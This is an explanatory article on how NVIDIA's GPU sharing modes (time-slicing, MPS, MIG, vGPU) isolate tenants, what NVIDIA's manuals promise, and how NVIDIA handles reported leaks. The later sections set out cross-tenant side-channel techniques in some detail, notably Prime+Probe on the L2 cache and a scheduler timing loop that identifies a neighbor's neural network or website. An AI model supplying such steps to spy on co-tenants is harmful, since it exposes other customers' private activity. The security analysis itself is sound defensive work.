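# GPU sharing modes: what isolation NVIDIA promises, and how those promises bear on which leaks get fixed

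## How do several customers share one GPU, and how can one learn about another?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out the same operation on thousands of pieces of data at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but neural networks also need enormous numbers of identical multiplications and additions, so GPUs became the standard hardware for training and running AI models, and NVIDIA became the dominant maker. Because GPUs are expensive and often partly idle, many data center operators let several tenants (customers, teams or users who need not trust each other) share one. NVIDIA offers four ways to do this: time-slicing, Multi-Process Service (MPS), Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) and virtual GPU (vGPU). Researchers have found ways for one tenant to learn something about another under all four, and NVIDIA has sometimes answered that the leak is not a bug or not a security issue. Judging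 that answer requires knowing what tenants still share in each mode.

### Why operators share

A job usually gets a whole GPU to itself, but most jobs need much less. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of jobs on one GPU cluster, found that half of them kept the GPU's compute units less than 5% busy on average, and that over 70% of single-GPU jobs used less than a fifth of the memory. *DeepShare* (2026) measured a university cluster with 219 GPUs for a week and found average compute utilization of 19.8%, even while jobs were queueing because their groups had used up fixed quotas. The production studies that *DeepShare* cites also found low overall utilization, from 25% to 52%, though university clusters may be unusually wasteful.

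### The parts of a GPU

A program starts on an ordinary processor (the CPU) and sends functions called kernels to the GPU to run. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the CPU, sets up the GPU's memory and queues the work. Data travels from the CPU's memory to the GPU's memory over a link called PCIe.

A GPU's compute units are called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The H100, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022, has 132 of them, according to Gu, Levine and colleagues in *Behind Bars*. Each SM has its own small, fast cache (L1), and all SMs share a larger one (L2), which holds 50 megabytes on the H100. The main GPU memory sits behind the L2 cache. Reads take longer the farther the data is from the SM. On an H100, *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (2026) measured about 17 nanoseconds for a read from L1, 145 from L2 and 353 from main memory.

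Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones using page tables that the driver has set up. Looking up a page table is slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang) describes three levels of TLB in NVIDIA GPUs, the last of which serves the whole chip.

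Each running GPU program has a context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, with its own page table and therefore its own address space. A program cannot read another's data directly, because none of its addresses map to that data. However, the caches and the last-level TLB can hold entries from several programs at once.

### Taking turns: time-slicing

GPUs use time-slicing by default. Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the driver keeps a list of contexts with work waiting, and a hardware scheduler gives each one in turn the whole GPU for a short time. Kernels from two contexts never run at the same time. One program's data copies may still overlap with another's kernels, according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026).

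Operators often set up time-slicing through Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* describes how an administrator can have Kubernetes present one GPU as, say, four replicas and assign them separately. The GPU divides its time equally among processes, not replicas, and a tenant may start as many processes as it likes, so a tenant with three busy processes gets three times as many turns as a neighbor with one. The tenants also share one pool of memory.

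All tenants therefore share everything on the chip, but at different times. Switching between them does not fully clear the chip. *A comprehensive evaluation of spatial co-execution on GPUs using MPS and MIG* (Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues, 2026) lists "some pollution of memory structures" among the drawbacks of switching, meaning that each program starts with caches partly full of the previous program's data.

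### Running side by side: MPS

When programs take turns on the whole GPU, a program that can fill only a tenth of it leaves the rest idle during its turn. Programs that join MPS become clients of a server process, and their kernels run at the same time instead of taking turns.

Descriptions of MPS differ on how far it separates its clients. Villarrubia and colleagues describe a single context that all clients share, and Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, write that MPS lacks the address-space isolation of true virtualization. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, however, each client has its own GPU address space and submits work directly to the hardware. NVIDIA ties this design to Volta, its 2017 GPU generation, and the single-context description fits older GPUs better. NVIDIA's account is the one to use for any GPU that an operator is likely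 to rent out today.

MPS clients still share the L2 cache, the memory and its bandwidth, the last-level TLB and the PCIe link. An administrator can cap the share of SMs that each client uses, and caps that add up to no more than 100% tend to keep clients on different SMs. But a cap doesn't reserve any SMs, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that kernels from different clients may still run on the same SM. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one Linux user at a time, and other users wait until that user's programs have finished. An optional mode removes this restriction.

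### Splitting the chip: MIG

MIG, which arrived with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware itself. The 40-gigabyte A100, the example in NVIDIA's *Concepts*, has eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes, each with its portion of the L2 cache and its own memory controllers, and seven slices of SMs. An administrator combines slices into GPU instances. The smallest instance takes one slice of each kind, so the GPU can hold seven of them, with one memory slice left over. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, each instance also gets its own ports on the crossbar (the switch that connects SMs to the L2 cache) and its own address lines to memory. Tenants in different instances run at the same time and should not interfere with each other.

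MIG instances are known to share two components. One is the PCIe link, which Gu and colleagues say MIG does not guarantee to protect. The other is the last-level TLB. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that an earlier study found it undivided.

MIG separates a program only from programs in other GPU instances. An operator can put several programs into one instance and let them share it by time-slicing or MPS, in which case they have only the separation from each other that time-slicing or MPS provides.

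### Containers, virtual machines and vGPU

Programs in containers can use any of these three modes. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine, but all containers on a machine share one operating system and one NVIDIA driver. A serious flaw in that driver therefore weakens the isolation between all of them.

A virtual machine (VM) has its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several VMs on one physical machine and keeps them apart. An operator can pass a whole GPU through to one VM, so no other VM shares it. To divide a GPU among VMs, the operator needs vGPU. Each VM then runs its own copy of the NVIDIA driver, and a manager program in the hypervisor handles the physical GPU, as NVIDIA's *Overview* describes. The manager reserves a fixed piece of GPU memory for each VM until someone removes that VM's vGPU.

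In the time-sliced form of vGPU, the VMs take turns on everything else. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* includes a log from a GPU with three VMs, which run in strict rotation for about 2.08 milliseconds each. That is 1/480 of a second, the default turn length when fewer than eight vGPUs share the GPU under one of the two strict schedulers. Administrators can set turns of 1 to 30 milliseconds. The default scheduler, called best effort, is looser and lets a VM use cycles that the others leave idle.

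In the MIG-backed form, each VM gets its own MIG instance and runs in parallel with the others. Two recent NVIDIA models, the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, also let several VMs take turns inside one instance.

| Mode | Compute units | L2 cache | GPU memory | Last-level TLB | PCIe link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | common, in turns | common | common pool | common | common |
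| MPS | common, at the same moment | common | common pool, optional limits | common | common |
| MIG | separate | separate | separate | common on GPUs that researchers examined | common |
| vGPU, time-sliced | common, in turns | common | separate, fixed size | common | common |
| vGPU, MIG-backed | separate | separate | separate | as for MIG | common |

### How one tenant learns about another

A side channel is an indirect sign, such as timing, from which an observer infers what another program is doing. The read times on the H100 are an example.

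A cache is divided into many small sets, and each address can go into only one of them. In the H100's L2 cache, a set has 16 places. An attacker's program can fill one set with its own data, wait a little, and then read the 16 items again one after another, using a kind of read that skips the L1 cache. If nothing has happened in between, all 16 items come from L2, and the reads take 16 × 145 = 2,320 nanoseconds in total. If another tenant's program has meanwhile read an item that belongs in the same set, the hardware has removed one of the attacker's items to make room, and that item now has to come from main memory. The total is then 15 × 145 + 353 = 2,528 nanoseconds. The attacker infers from the extra 208 nanoseconds that somebody else was active and which set they used.

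Security researchers call this technique Prime+Probe. Real read times are more scattered than those in the example, and on the H100 they settle at an in-between value of about 269 nanoseconds when a program's own data nearly fills the L2 cache. Attackers therefore repeat the measurement many times over many sets and compare the resulting pattern with patterns recorded from known programs. Jin and colleagues used the last-level TLB this way to identify web pages that a neighbor was viewing on a virtual desktop.

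The signs one tenant can observe of another depend on whether they run at the same time or take turns. Some signs arise only when two programs use the same hardware at once, for instance when both send data over one link. Jin and colleagues point out that taking turns on the GPU rules these out, leaving signs that outlast a turn, such as the contents of a cache or TLB. Kim and colleagues found that the length of the other program's turn is also a sign, and it doesn't depend on leftover contents. MPS clients run at the same time, so they can observe both momentary and lasting signs.

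In a covert channel, two cooperating programs use the same kind of sign to pass messages across a barrier meant to separate them. In the cache example, the sender would disturb the agreed set to transmit a 1 and leave it alone to transmit a 0. Two VMs that alternate in turns of 2.08 milliseconds complete about 240 rounds a second, so one set could carry up to 240 bits a second, and many sets together could carry far more. Because a covert channel requires the attacker to already have a program running on the victim's side, it is weaker evidence of danger than a side channel, which needs no cooperation from the victim. Researchers often build the covert channel first, though, because it proves that a signal crosses the barrier.

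Other attacks read another program's data directly, so the attacker obtains the contents themselves, such as a model's weights or the text of a prompt. Wang and Oswald class such attacks as architectural and give weak memory isolation as one cause. Some flaws let an attacker do more than read data. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which the university's researchers presented in 2026 and which can end in a takeover of the whole system. In the cache example, by contrast, the attacker accesses only its own memory and the hardware works as designed, so a vendor can dispute whether a side channel is a bug.

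### Five kinds of isolation

A GPU can keep tenants apart in one respect and fail to in another, so a comparison of these modes needs separate names for five meanings of "isolation."

Address-space isolation means that one program cannot read or write another's memory through ordinary memory accesses. Separate page tables provide it.

Capacity isolation means that one program cannot use up memory reserved for another. Two programs with separate address spaces can still draw on the same pool of memory, so if one uses too much, the other can get an out-of-memory error. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* similarly warns customers that heavy memory use by one workload can affect the rest. A phrase like "memory isolation" may refer to either separate address spaces or reserved capacity, so readers have to work out which is meant.

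Fault isolation means that a crash or error in one program does not stop another. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) identify MPS's lack of fault isolation as an obstacle to using it in clusters with many tenants, since a fault in one process can end all the processes running beside it. In an example from NVIDIA with three GPUs, client A uses the first, client B the first and second, client C the second, and client D the third. If A causes a fatal fault, B and C stop too, even though C shares no GPU with A, and only D keeps running.

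Performance isolation means that one program's load does not slow another. In tests by Villarrubia and colleagues, MPS made programs up to 30% faster, but about 30% slower when they competed for memory. MIG removed that competition.

Side-channel isolation means that one program cannot infer another's activity from timing or other indirect signs. None of the other four kinds of isolation guarantees it. The attacker in the cache example stays within its own address space, takes no memory reserved for others and causes no crashes. Performance isolation comes closest because it limits slowdowns, and a slowdown that a tenant can measure could reveal another tenant's activity. But engineers judge performance by throughput and typical delay, and a patient attacker may still detect a delay too small to bother any customer.

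### What happens when someone reports a flaw

NVIDIA's product security incident response team (PSIRT) judges reports of security flaws in its products. Researchers submit reports through a disclosure program on the platform Intigriti. They must name the product and version, explain how the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and supply a proof of concept that NVIDIA's engineers can reproduce. The program pays no bounties. It excludes theoretical issues with no realistic way to exploit them, which leaves the PSIRT some room for judgment when a report concerns a side channel.

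Researchers who use the program agree not to disclose a flaw until NVIDIA gives written permission. This embargo is meant to give the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers hear of the flaw. Gu and colleagues reported their finding about MIG on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo on July 25 and lifted it on October 13.

Meanwhile, the PSIRT investigates and rates the severity from 0 to 10 on a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. NVIDIA (2022) explains in its policy that this rating reflects average risk across many different installations, and it encourages customers to score their own. The two scores could differ widely for a leak between tenants, which is harmless on a workstation with one user but serious in a cloud where strangers share a chip.

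If NVIDIA fixes the flaw, it normally publishes a security bulletin with a patch or a workaround. It may also issue a faster security notice, with or without a complete fix, when a flaw has attracted wide attention or attackers are likely to use it. The flaw may receive a number in the public catalog Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which administrators and their scanning tools use to track what they need to patch. NVIDIA's policy is to assign CVE numbers to resolved issues in its product code that require customers to download a remedy. A leak that NVIDIA decides not to fix does not meet that condition, so an administrator who relies on CVE numbers may never hear of it.

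NVIDIA may also decline to fix a reported issue. The policy states that "not all issues identified may be addressed". When Jin and colleagues reported their TLB attack on vGPU, NVIDIA imposed an embargo, then lifted it on March 21, 2025, after deciding that the issue was not a bug.

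## What isolation does NVIDIA say each sharing mode provides?

Whether a leak between tenants counts as a bug depends partly on what NVIDIA promised. A separation is a declared boundary if the vendor claims in its own documents that its product enforces it. A leak across a declared boundary means the product has failed to do what the vendor claimed. For any other leak, the vendor can answer that the product works as described.

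NVIDIA describes its sharing modes in separate manuals, which use "isolation" in different senses. The table sorts NVIDIA's statements by the five kinds of isolation. "Not mentioned" means that NVIDIA's description of a mode's isolation does not address that kind.

| Mode | Address-space | Capacity | Fault | Performance | Side-channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | promised | denied | denied between replicas, promised between contexts | denied, apart from equal turns for each process | not mentioned |
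| MPS | promised | optional | limited | limited | not mentioned |
| MPS with a multi-user server | unclear | optional | limited, and one user's fault can stop another's program | limited | not mentioned |
| vGPU, time-sliced | promised | promised | promised | depends on the scheduler | not mentioned |
| MIG | promised | promised | promised | promised | not mentioned |
| vGPU, MIG-backed | promised | promised | promised | promised | not mentioned |

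Several of these entries rest on a reading of loose wording, and some of the wording changed during 2026.

### Time-slicing

NVIDIA's main statement about time-slicing is in version 26.7 of the guide to its GPU Operator, the software that sets up GPUs in Kubernetes. NVIDIA writes that, unlike with MIG, "there is no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", but that for some workloads time-slicing is still better than not sharing at all.

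Time-slicing does provide address-space isolation under NVIDIA's own definitions, so the sentence does not mean that one tenant can read another's memory. Programs that take turns run in separate GPU contexts, each with its own page table. NVIDIA's MIG user guide (2025) lists fault isolation, separate scheduling and a "distinct address space" as properties of a context, and the newer edition contains the same list.

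Time-slicing does not provide capacity isolation. A replica is only an entry in the list of resources that Kubernetes allocates, and no memory is reserved for it. If an administrator presents a 40-gigabyte GPU as four replicas, no tenant gets 10 gigabytes of its own, and the first program to request 35 gigabytes can have them. The comparison with MIG in the same guide fits this reading, because NVIDIA describes a MIG instance, which has a fixed amount of memory, as a "mini-GPU".

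The "fault" half of the sentence is harder to reconcile with the definition of a context. NVIDIA says in one manual that every context has fault isolation, and in the other that there is none between replicas. The difference may depend on how serious the fault is. A program that reads outside its own memory might lose only its own context, while a fault that forces the whole GPU to restart stops every program on it. NVIDIA doesn't confirm this in either passage. A tenant whose job has to survive its neighbors' mistakes should assume there is no fault isolation between replicas.

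NVIDIA also declines to promise a share of computing power. The GPU divides its time among processes, so a tenant gains nothing by requesting two replicas instead of one. An administrator can turn on a setting that rejects requests for more than one replica. According to the guide, the setting is meant to make users aware that requesting extra replicas doesn't help.

Tenants can tell when a GPU is shared because, by default, the software adds the suffix "-SHARED" to its product name in Kubernetes. They can use that label to choose or avoid machines with shared GPUs. Under time-slicing, NVIDIA's tool for exporting GPU measurements can't link its measurements to individual containers, so an operator who notices odd activity on a GPU has to find another way to trace it to a tenant.

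### The advice that disappeared from the MPS guide

NVIDIA used to tell operators who should share a GPU through MPS. The May 15, 2025 edition of NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* recommended it only for "cooperative processes effectively acting as a single application", such as an MPI job, in which a program splits a scientific calculation among many processes that exchange messages. Unrelated customers do not fit that description.

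A copy of NVIDIA's Chinese documentation site stored in March 2026, for version 590 of *Multi-Process Service*, still included the sentence. By July 2026 the sentence was no longer on the main site. In a copy of the same page stored in October 2026, the passage on memory protection opens by saying that MPS clients have "fully isolated GPU address spaces", with no advice before it.

NVIDIA very probably dropped the advice, although it reorganized the guide around the same time and could have moved it. The advice is not on the guide's front page or in the pages on architecture, when to use MPS, common tasks or memory limits. It is also missing from the *Quick Start*, the *Troubleshooting Guide*, the reference pages for the old and new control programs (*Legacy MPS v2 Interface* and *MPS v3 Interface*), and *MPS v3 Namespaces*, which covers dividing a server's resources among groups of clients.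 That leaves only reference pages on configuration files, environment variables and logs, which would be odd places for advice about whom to trust.

The opening sentence of the current *Multi-Process Service* guide still describes MPS as a service for "co-operative" workflows, but its wording is broader than before. In a copy from December 2025, NVIDIA described the intended programs as "typically MPI jobs". The current sentence leaves out MPI and adds "multi-application" workflows. An operator who reads only the new version would be unlikely to conclude that unrelated customers should not share a GPU through MPS.

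NVIDIA's reason for the old advice helps to explain the change. It recommended cooperative processes so that certain limits on memory protection and error containment would be acceptable. The memory limits applied to GPUs older than Volta, on which all clients used different parts of one address space. A kernel that wrote past the end of its own data could change another client's data without causing an error. NVIDIA has since removed the material on those GPUs, and with it the memory protection reason for the advice, but the error containment reason still holds because those limits are still in the guide.

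NVIDIA never gave side channels as a reason for this advice. An operator who followed it would have avoided the problem anyway, because data doesn't need to be kept secret between the processes of a single application.

The date of a report therefore matters when judging NVIDIA's reply. When researchers reported an MPS leak in 2025, NVIDIA could point to the MPS manual, which told operators not to let unrelated users share a GPU. The current manual no longer includes that instruction.

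### What MPS promises now

MPS clients have separate address spaces, and the MIG user guide supports this. In a table comparing ways to run work in parallel, NVIDIA lists "memory protection" as present for MPS but "error isolation" and guaranteed memory bandwidth as absent. NVIDIA also notes there that people have used MPS for unrelated applications "while accepting the challenges that such a solution brings".

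Capacity isolation is new and optional. The older mechanism lets an administrator limit how much GPU memory each client may take, but NVIDIA sets no limit by default, and a tenant who starts three clients can take three times as much. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes a newer mechanism that limits memory for a whole container or other group of processes. It requires version 13.4 or later of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and its stated purpose is to ensure that "a single tenant cannot monopolize the GPU". The word "tenant" is notable because a year earlier the manual recommended MPS only for parts of a single application.

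Each group has a soft and a hard memory limit. It is guaranteed memory up to the soft limit and can borrow memory that others aren't using, up to the hard limit. Suppose two tenants share a 16-gigabyte GPU, each with a soft limit of 8 gigabytes and a hard limit of 12. Tenant A holds 12, including 4 borrowed, and tenant B holds the other 4. B then requests 1 more. No memory is free, but B is still below its soft limit, so the driver signals the MPS server to make room. The server ends A's whole program instead of reclaiming only the borrowed memory, and B's request succeeds on a second try.

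A tenant that stays under its soft limit gets something close to reserved memory, as long as the soft limits don't add up to more than the GPU's total memory. The mechanism doesn't work with MIG. With Docker, a common container system, a limit that the administrator sets on a parent group may not reach the container inside it, which leaves the full GPU visible to that container. When the limits do apply, a program that checks free memory gets a figure based on its own limit instead of the state of the whole device. NVIDIA presents this as bookkeeping, but it should also make it harder for one tenant to track another's memory use.

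Fault isolation remains weak. After a fatal fault, the MPS server admits no new clients to the affected GPUs until all the affected clients have exited, and NVIDIA makes the clients responsible for exiting. A client that ignores the fault can therefore keep new clients out until an administrator removes it. Even without a fault, if a user stops a client with Ctrl-C while it still has work on the GPU, the other clients may hang, fail or end up with corrupted results. NVIDIA gives administrators a command that ends a client safely, but nothing in the guide indicates that anything prevents a careless or hostile tenant from using Ctrl-C instead.

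Since driver version r610, operators can reduce this risk with static SM partitions, which give a group of clients exclusive use of some of the GPU's SMs. According to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, the driver can then identify which partition an SM fault came from and stop only the client responsible. NVIDIA calls this partial isolation and warns that it does not guarantee that every GPU or system failure will be contained. The drawback is that other clients cannot use a partition's idle SMs.

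Static partitions also improve performance isolation because they guarantee that clients in different partitions run on separate SMs, which percentage caps only make likely. These clients still compete for the L2 cache and memory bandwidth. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, the documentation for a driver that assigns GPUs to containers, says that isolation in the ordinary setup extends only to the configured thread and memory caps, with "no hard throughput guarantees". An administrator can also give some clients lower priority, but NVIDIA calls priorities a hint to the driver and does not guarantee the order in which work runs.

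Locality domains, another recent feature, add no new barrier between tenants. On some Blackwell and newer GPUs, they present one GPU as several smaller devices, each with compute units close to its memory, to improve speed. The devices can address each other's memory directly, and an allocation on one may reduce the memory free on another.

### What a multi-user MPS server gives up

By default, MPS serves one Linux user at a time, so kernels from different users never run simultaneously. An optional multi-user server accepts clients from different users at once. NVIDIA describes this option as "dropping isolation between users", and on its architecture page it asks administrators to make sure that this isolation "can be safely disregarded" before they enable it. All clients then appear to the server to be run by root, the Linux account with full administrative rights. They write to the same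 log files, and a fatal fault in one user's program may crash another's.

NVIDIA does not specify which kind of isolation users lose. It makes no exception for this mode when it says that GPU address spaces are separate, so one client probably still can't read another's memory through ordinary accesses. Users clearly lose the separation in time, based on NVIDIA's description. Clients that all appear as root might also lose protections that depend on user identity, which NVIDIA does not list.

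The warning is also easy to miss. The *Troubleshooting Guide* has an entry for clients that can't connect because their user ID differs from the server's. NVIDIA suggests either running a multi-user server or giving all clients the same user ID. Both remedies put the clients on one server, but the entry has no warning about isolation. MPS checks a client's Linux user ID, not which customer it belongs to, so if an operator runs every customer's container under the same ID, the default mode admits them all at once.

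### vGPU

NVIDIA makes firmer claims for virtual machines. It says time-sliced vGPU provides strong memory and fault isolation, but recommends it for workloads with less strict needs. In an older technical brief, NVIDIA marks both time-sliced vGPU and MIG as suitable for multiple tenants.

"Memory isolation" covers more here than in the time-slicing guide, because vGPU reserves memory for each VM and so provides the capacity isolation that plain time-slicing lacks. Performance isolation depends on the scheduler. With the default scheduler, a VM's speed can vary with how busy the other VMs are.

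The MIG user guide also suggests that NVIDIA regards vGPU as a boundary in its own right. NVIDIA writes there that MIG lets several vGPUs run in parallel "while preserving the isolation guarantees that vGPU provides", which implies that vGPU already had such guarantees without MIG. NVIDIA doesn't list them in that passage, so it's unclear from the wording whether they cover side channels. But the wording makes it hard to treat time-sliced vGPU as merely a convenience for people who already trust each other, as one could treat MPS under the old advice.

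NVIDIA makes stronger claims for the MIG-backed form. Its *MIG-Backed vGPU* describes "hardware-level isolation", in which each VM has exclusive access to the resources of its GPU instance, and says workloads run in parallel "without competing for shared resources". That last phrase is too strong if taken literally, because VMs in different instances on one GPU still share its PCIe link. NVIDIA recommends the MIG-backed form for high-priority workloads that need guarantees.

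### MIG

NVIDIA makes its broadest isolation promise for MIG. In the user guide, it describes MIG as a way to divide a GPU "securely" into as many as seven instances. It adds that, for cloud providers with many tenants, MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

The guide lists the parts that each instance has to itself, including crossbar ports and memory controllers. A program should therefore get the same cache space and memory bandwidth even when a program in another instance keeps overwriting its own cache or uses all of its own bandwidth. NVIDIA's newer edition of the guide keeps this wording, including the promises of "predictable throughput and latency" and of fault isolation between VMs, containers or processes.

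MIG also blocks a legitimate way of sharing memory. CUDA normally lets one process give another access to part of its GPU memory, but this does not work between processes in different GPU instances.

The promise applies to GPU instances, which an operator can divide further into compute instances. A GPU instance with four slices of SMs can hold four compute instances, each with its own SMs. But all four share the GPU instance's memory, its part of the L2 cache and its engines for copying data, and their programs can give each other access to GPU memory. A customer who rents a compute instance and shares the GPU instance with strangers gets less isolation than the guide's introduction suggests.

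NVIDIA's list of separate parts omits the last-level TLB and the PCIe link. The guide comes closest to mentioning the link when it describes copy engines, which move data between the GPU's memory and the rest of the machine. On the 40-gigabyte A100, even the smallest instance gets its own copy engine, so seven tenants can each have one, but all seven engines send their data over the same link. NVIDIA's claim of separate paths concerns the GPU's internal memory system, and within that limit the list is consistent with what researchers found about MIG's shared parts, but the general statement about cloud tenants has no such limit.

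On its product page, NVIDIA advertises MIG under the heading "Run Workloads in Parallel, Securely". It supports this claim with dedicated hardware, guaranteed quality of service and fault isolation, which keeps a failed program in one instance from affecting programs in the others. Those are mostly claims about reliability. A customer could fairly expect "securely" to include secrecy too, but the explanation doesn't cover it.

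On the same page, NVIDIA claims that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the generations that include the H100 and B200) isolate each MIG instance "with confidential computing". Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data in use, even from the machine's operator, for example by encrypting data that leaves the chip. NVIDIA's claim doesn't include a driver version or configuration in which both features work together. The claim is advertising copy, so before selling the combination, an operator should check that it is on the list of supported configurations for its own GPU and driver.

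Even where the combination works, it addresses a somewhat different threat. Encryption stops a dishonest operator from reading data as it travels over the PCIe link, but it does not by itself hide when the data travels or how much there is. A neighbor who measures delays on the link needs only that timing and volume information.

### Where the manuals are silent

NVIDIA's guide to time-slicing, its main pages on MPS and the MIG guide's chapters on concepts and deployment cover address spaces, amounts of memory, faults and speed, but do not mention side channels. The comparison table in the MIG guide has rows for memory protection, memory bandwidth and error isolation, but none for what one program can infer about another. NVIDIA therefore neither promises side-channel isolation in these guides nor warns operators that it is absent.

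NVIDIA comes closest to a promise when it says that MIG clients cannot "impact the work or scheduling" of others. Read literally, this statement rules out every side channel that depends on one client delaying another, including those on the PCIe link. An attacker who times a cache or a link is measuring how the victim affects the attacker's own work.

NVIDIA's engineers probably meant something narrower, since the next sentences are about throughput, latency and quality of service. By that standard, a delay of a few hundred nanoseconds would not count as an impact. But a cloud provider could reasonably have taken the statement at face value, because NVIDIA addressed it to providers with many tenants, without qualification, in the introduction to a feature that it says divides a GPU "securely".

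## What did NVIDIA answer when leaks were found under time-slicing and MPS?

NVIDIA's guide to time-slicing does not mention side channels, so a side channel there breaks no promise in the guide. Kim and colleagues found one in the scheduler and presented it at USENIX Security 2026. They report that NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but said such leaks are hard to remove without a large loss of speed. By contrast, NVIDIA gave an earlier leak between programs on a shared GPU a CVE number in 2018 and released a fix in 2019.

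### How an idle program times its neighbor

When two programs take turns on a GPU, each turn has a maximum length but no minimum. A program that runs out of work after half a millisecond gives up the GPU early. The length of its turns therefore depends on what it is computing, and Kim and colleagues found a way for the other program to measure that length.

The attacker's program runs an empty loop in a single-threaded kernel and has CUDA record the time just before the kernel starts and just after it ends. If the kernel finishes within one turn on the GPU, the difference between the two times is the kernel's own running time. If it is slightly too long, the GPU interrupts it, gives the victim a turn, and then finishes it, so the difference also includes the victim's turn. The attacker knows how long the loop takes when it runs alone and subtracts that to get the length of the victim's turn.

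For this to work, the attacker has to know the maximum length of a turn, which NVIDIA has not fully documented for the default scheduler. The researchers ran loops of 0.5 to 10 milliseconds, first alone and then beside a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices for about 1.8 milliseconds. Short loops took the same time in both cases. Once a loop reached about 2.1 milliseconds, it took roughly 2 milliseconds longer beside the other program. All three GPUs they tested had the same limit.

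On one of the GPUs, the researchers then chose a loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds to run. A turn lasts 2.1 milliseconds, so the loop fills one turn and finishes 0.4 milliseconds into the next, with exactly one of the victim's turns in between. Measuring adds about 0.2 milliseconds. If the victim uses the GPU for 0.5 milliseconds, the attacker measures 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.2 milliseconds. If the victim uses its whole turn, the attacker measures 4.8 milliseconds. Repeating the measurement thousands of times shows the attacker how the victim's use of the GPU rises and falls. Longer loops, which capture two or three of the victim's turns, gave noisier results.

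The attacker only needs permission to run ordinary CUDA code on the same GPU, without administrator rights or help from the victim. The loop barely touches the caches or memory, so dividing the caches between tenants would not stop the attack, and a detector that looks for unusual cache activity would probably miss it. A malicious web page could not easily run this attack, because a browser's compiler would probably delete an empty loop and the timers available to web pages are unsuitable.

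### What the turns give away

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on three NVIDIA consumer cards released between 2018 and 2022, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090. In one experiment, the victim trained one of 20 well-known image recognition networks. The attacker had recorded the turn lengths of all 20 beforehand and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The networks leave visibly different traces. VGG-13, for example, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern is longer.

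The classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.40%. This score combines how often it is right when it names a network with how often it recognizes that network when the victim trains it. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. The score was 94.80% when the victim trained on images the attacker had used in preparation and 94.00% when the images were new, so the turns mostly reflect the network's structure rather than its training data.

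The researchers call this "model recovery," but the attacker learns only which of 20 public designs the victim is training, and gets none of the weights or training images. A company's secret design would not be on the attacker's list. Turn lengths might still reveal something about an unfamiliar network, such as its approximate number of layers, but the researchers did not test that.

In the other experiment, the victim opened one of 200 popular websites in Chrome, which uses the GPU to draw pages. The blinking text cursor on Google's home page produces a regular pulse of GPU activity. Microsoft's home page produces two bursts as images load, and TikTok's keeps the GPU steadily busy with video. The attacker's first guess was right 92.84% of the time on average, against 0.5% for random guessing. Needing a list of candidates is less of a limitation here, since an attacker may only want to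 know whether someone visits a few particular sites.

In these experiments the attacker and the victim had the GPU to themselves. On a busy GPU other programs take turns too, and their turns get mixed into the measurements. The researchers repeated the network experiment on the RTX 4090 with one, two or three copies of a benchmark program in the background, and the average F1 score fell to 73.74%. The result depended heavily on whether the attacker had prepared for the right amount of background work:

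| Background load | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same during preparation and attack (average) | 85.87% |
| Different during preparation and attack (average) | 67.67% |
| Worst case: one copy during preparation, three during attack | 50.16% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use nvidia-smi, a standard monitoring tool, to check how busy the GPU is and adapt. But real tenants start and stop unrelated jobs, which should be harder to prepare for than copies of one benchmark. The researchers tested the attack only on their own machine, so the success rate against a stranger's job on a rented GPU is unknown, though it is probably well below 94%.

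### Why the leak persists with MPS on

The researchers also found that the attack works with MPS enabled, but this does not show that one MPS client can use it against another. MPS clients run at the same time, so there are no turns to measure. When the researchers ran their loop beside the matrix program under MPS, the extra delay disappeared.

The leak persists under MPS because only CUDA programs can join it. The GPU still alternates between MPS clients and programs that draw graphics, such as Chrome, so an attacker who is an MPS client can time a browser's turns on the same GPU. The attack on websites did slightly better with MPS (93.56%) than without it (92.11%).

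This attack matters where graphics and CUDA programs from different people run on one GPU, as they might on a shared workstation. NVIDIA's old advice to use MPS only for cooperating processes would not have helped there, because the victim's browser is not an MPS client. The attack is not a threat to a company that uses MPS only to share GPUs among AI jobs.

But MPS clients can learn about each other in other ways. *Veiled Pathways* describes four sources of leaks that work under MPS without administrator rights: changes in the GPU's memory speed, and how busy its video encoder, video decoder and JPEG engine are. All four are outside the SMs, so capping each client's share of the SMs does not close them.

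### NVIDIA's reply on cost

Kim and colleagues report that NVIDIA compared the threat to other microarchitectural side channels, which are leaks through a chip's internal workings. NVIDIA said these are difficult to eliminate entirely without significantly reducing performance. For users in highly privacy-sensitive environments, it recommended MIG and confidential computing, available on recent server GPUs, to keep untrusted workloads from sharing a GPU.

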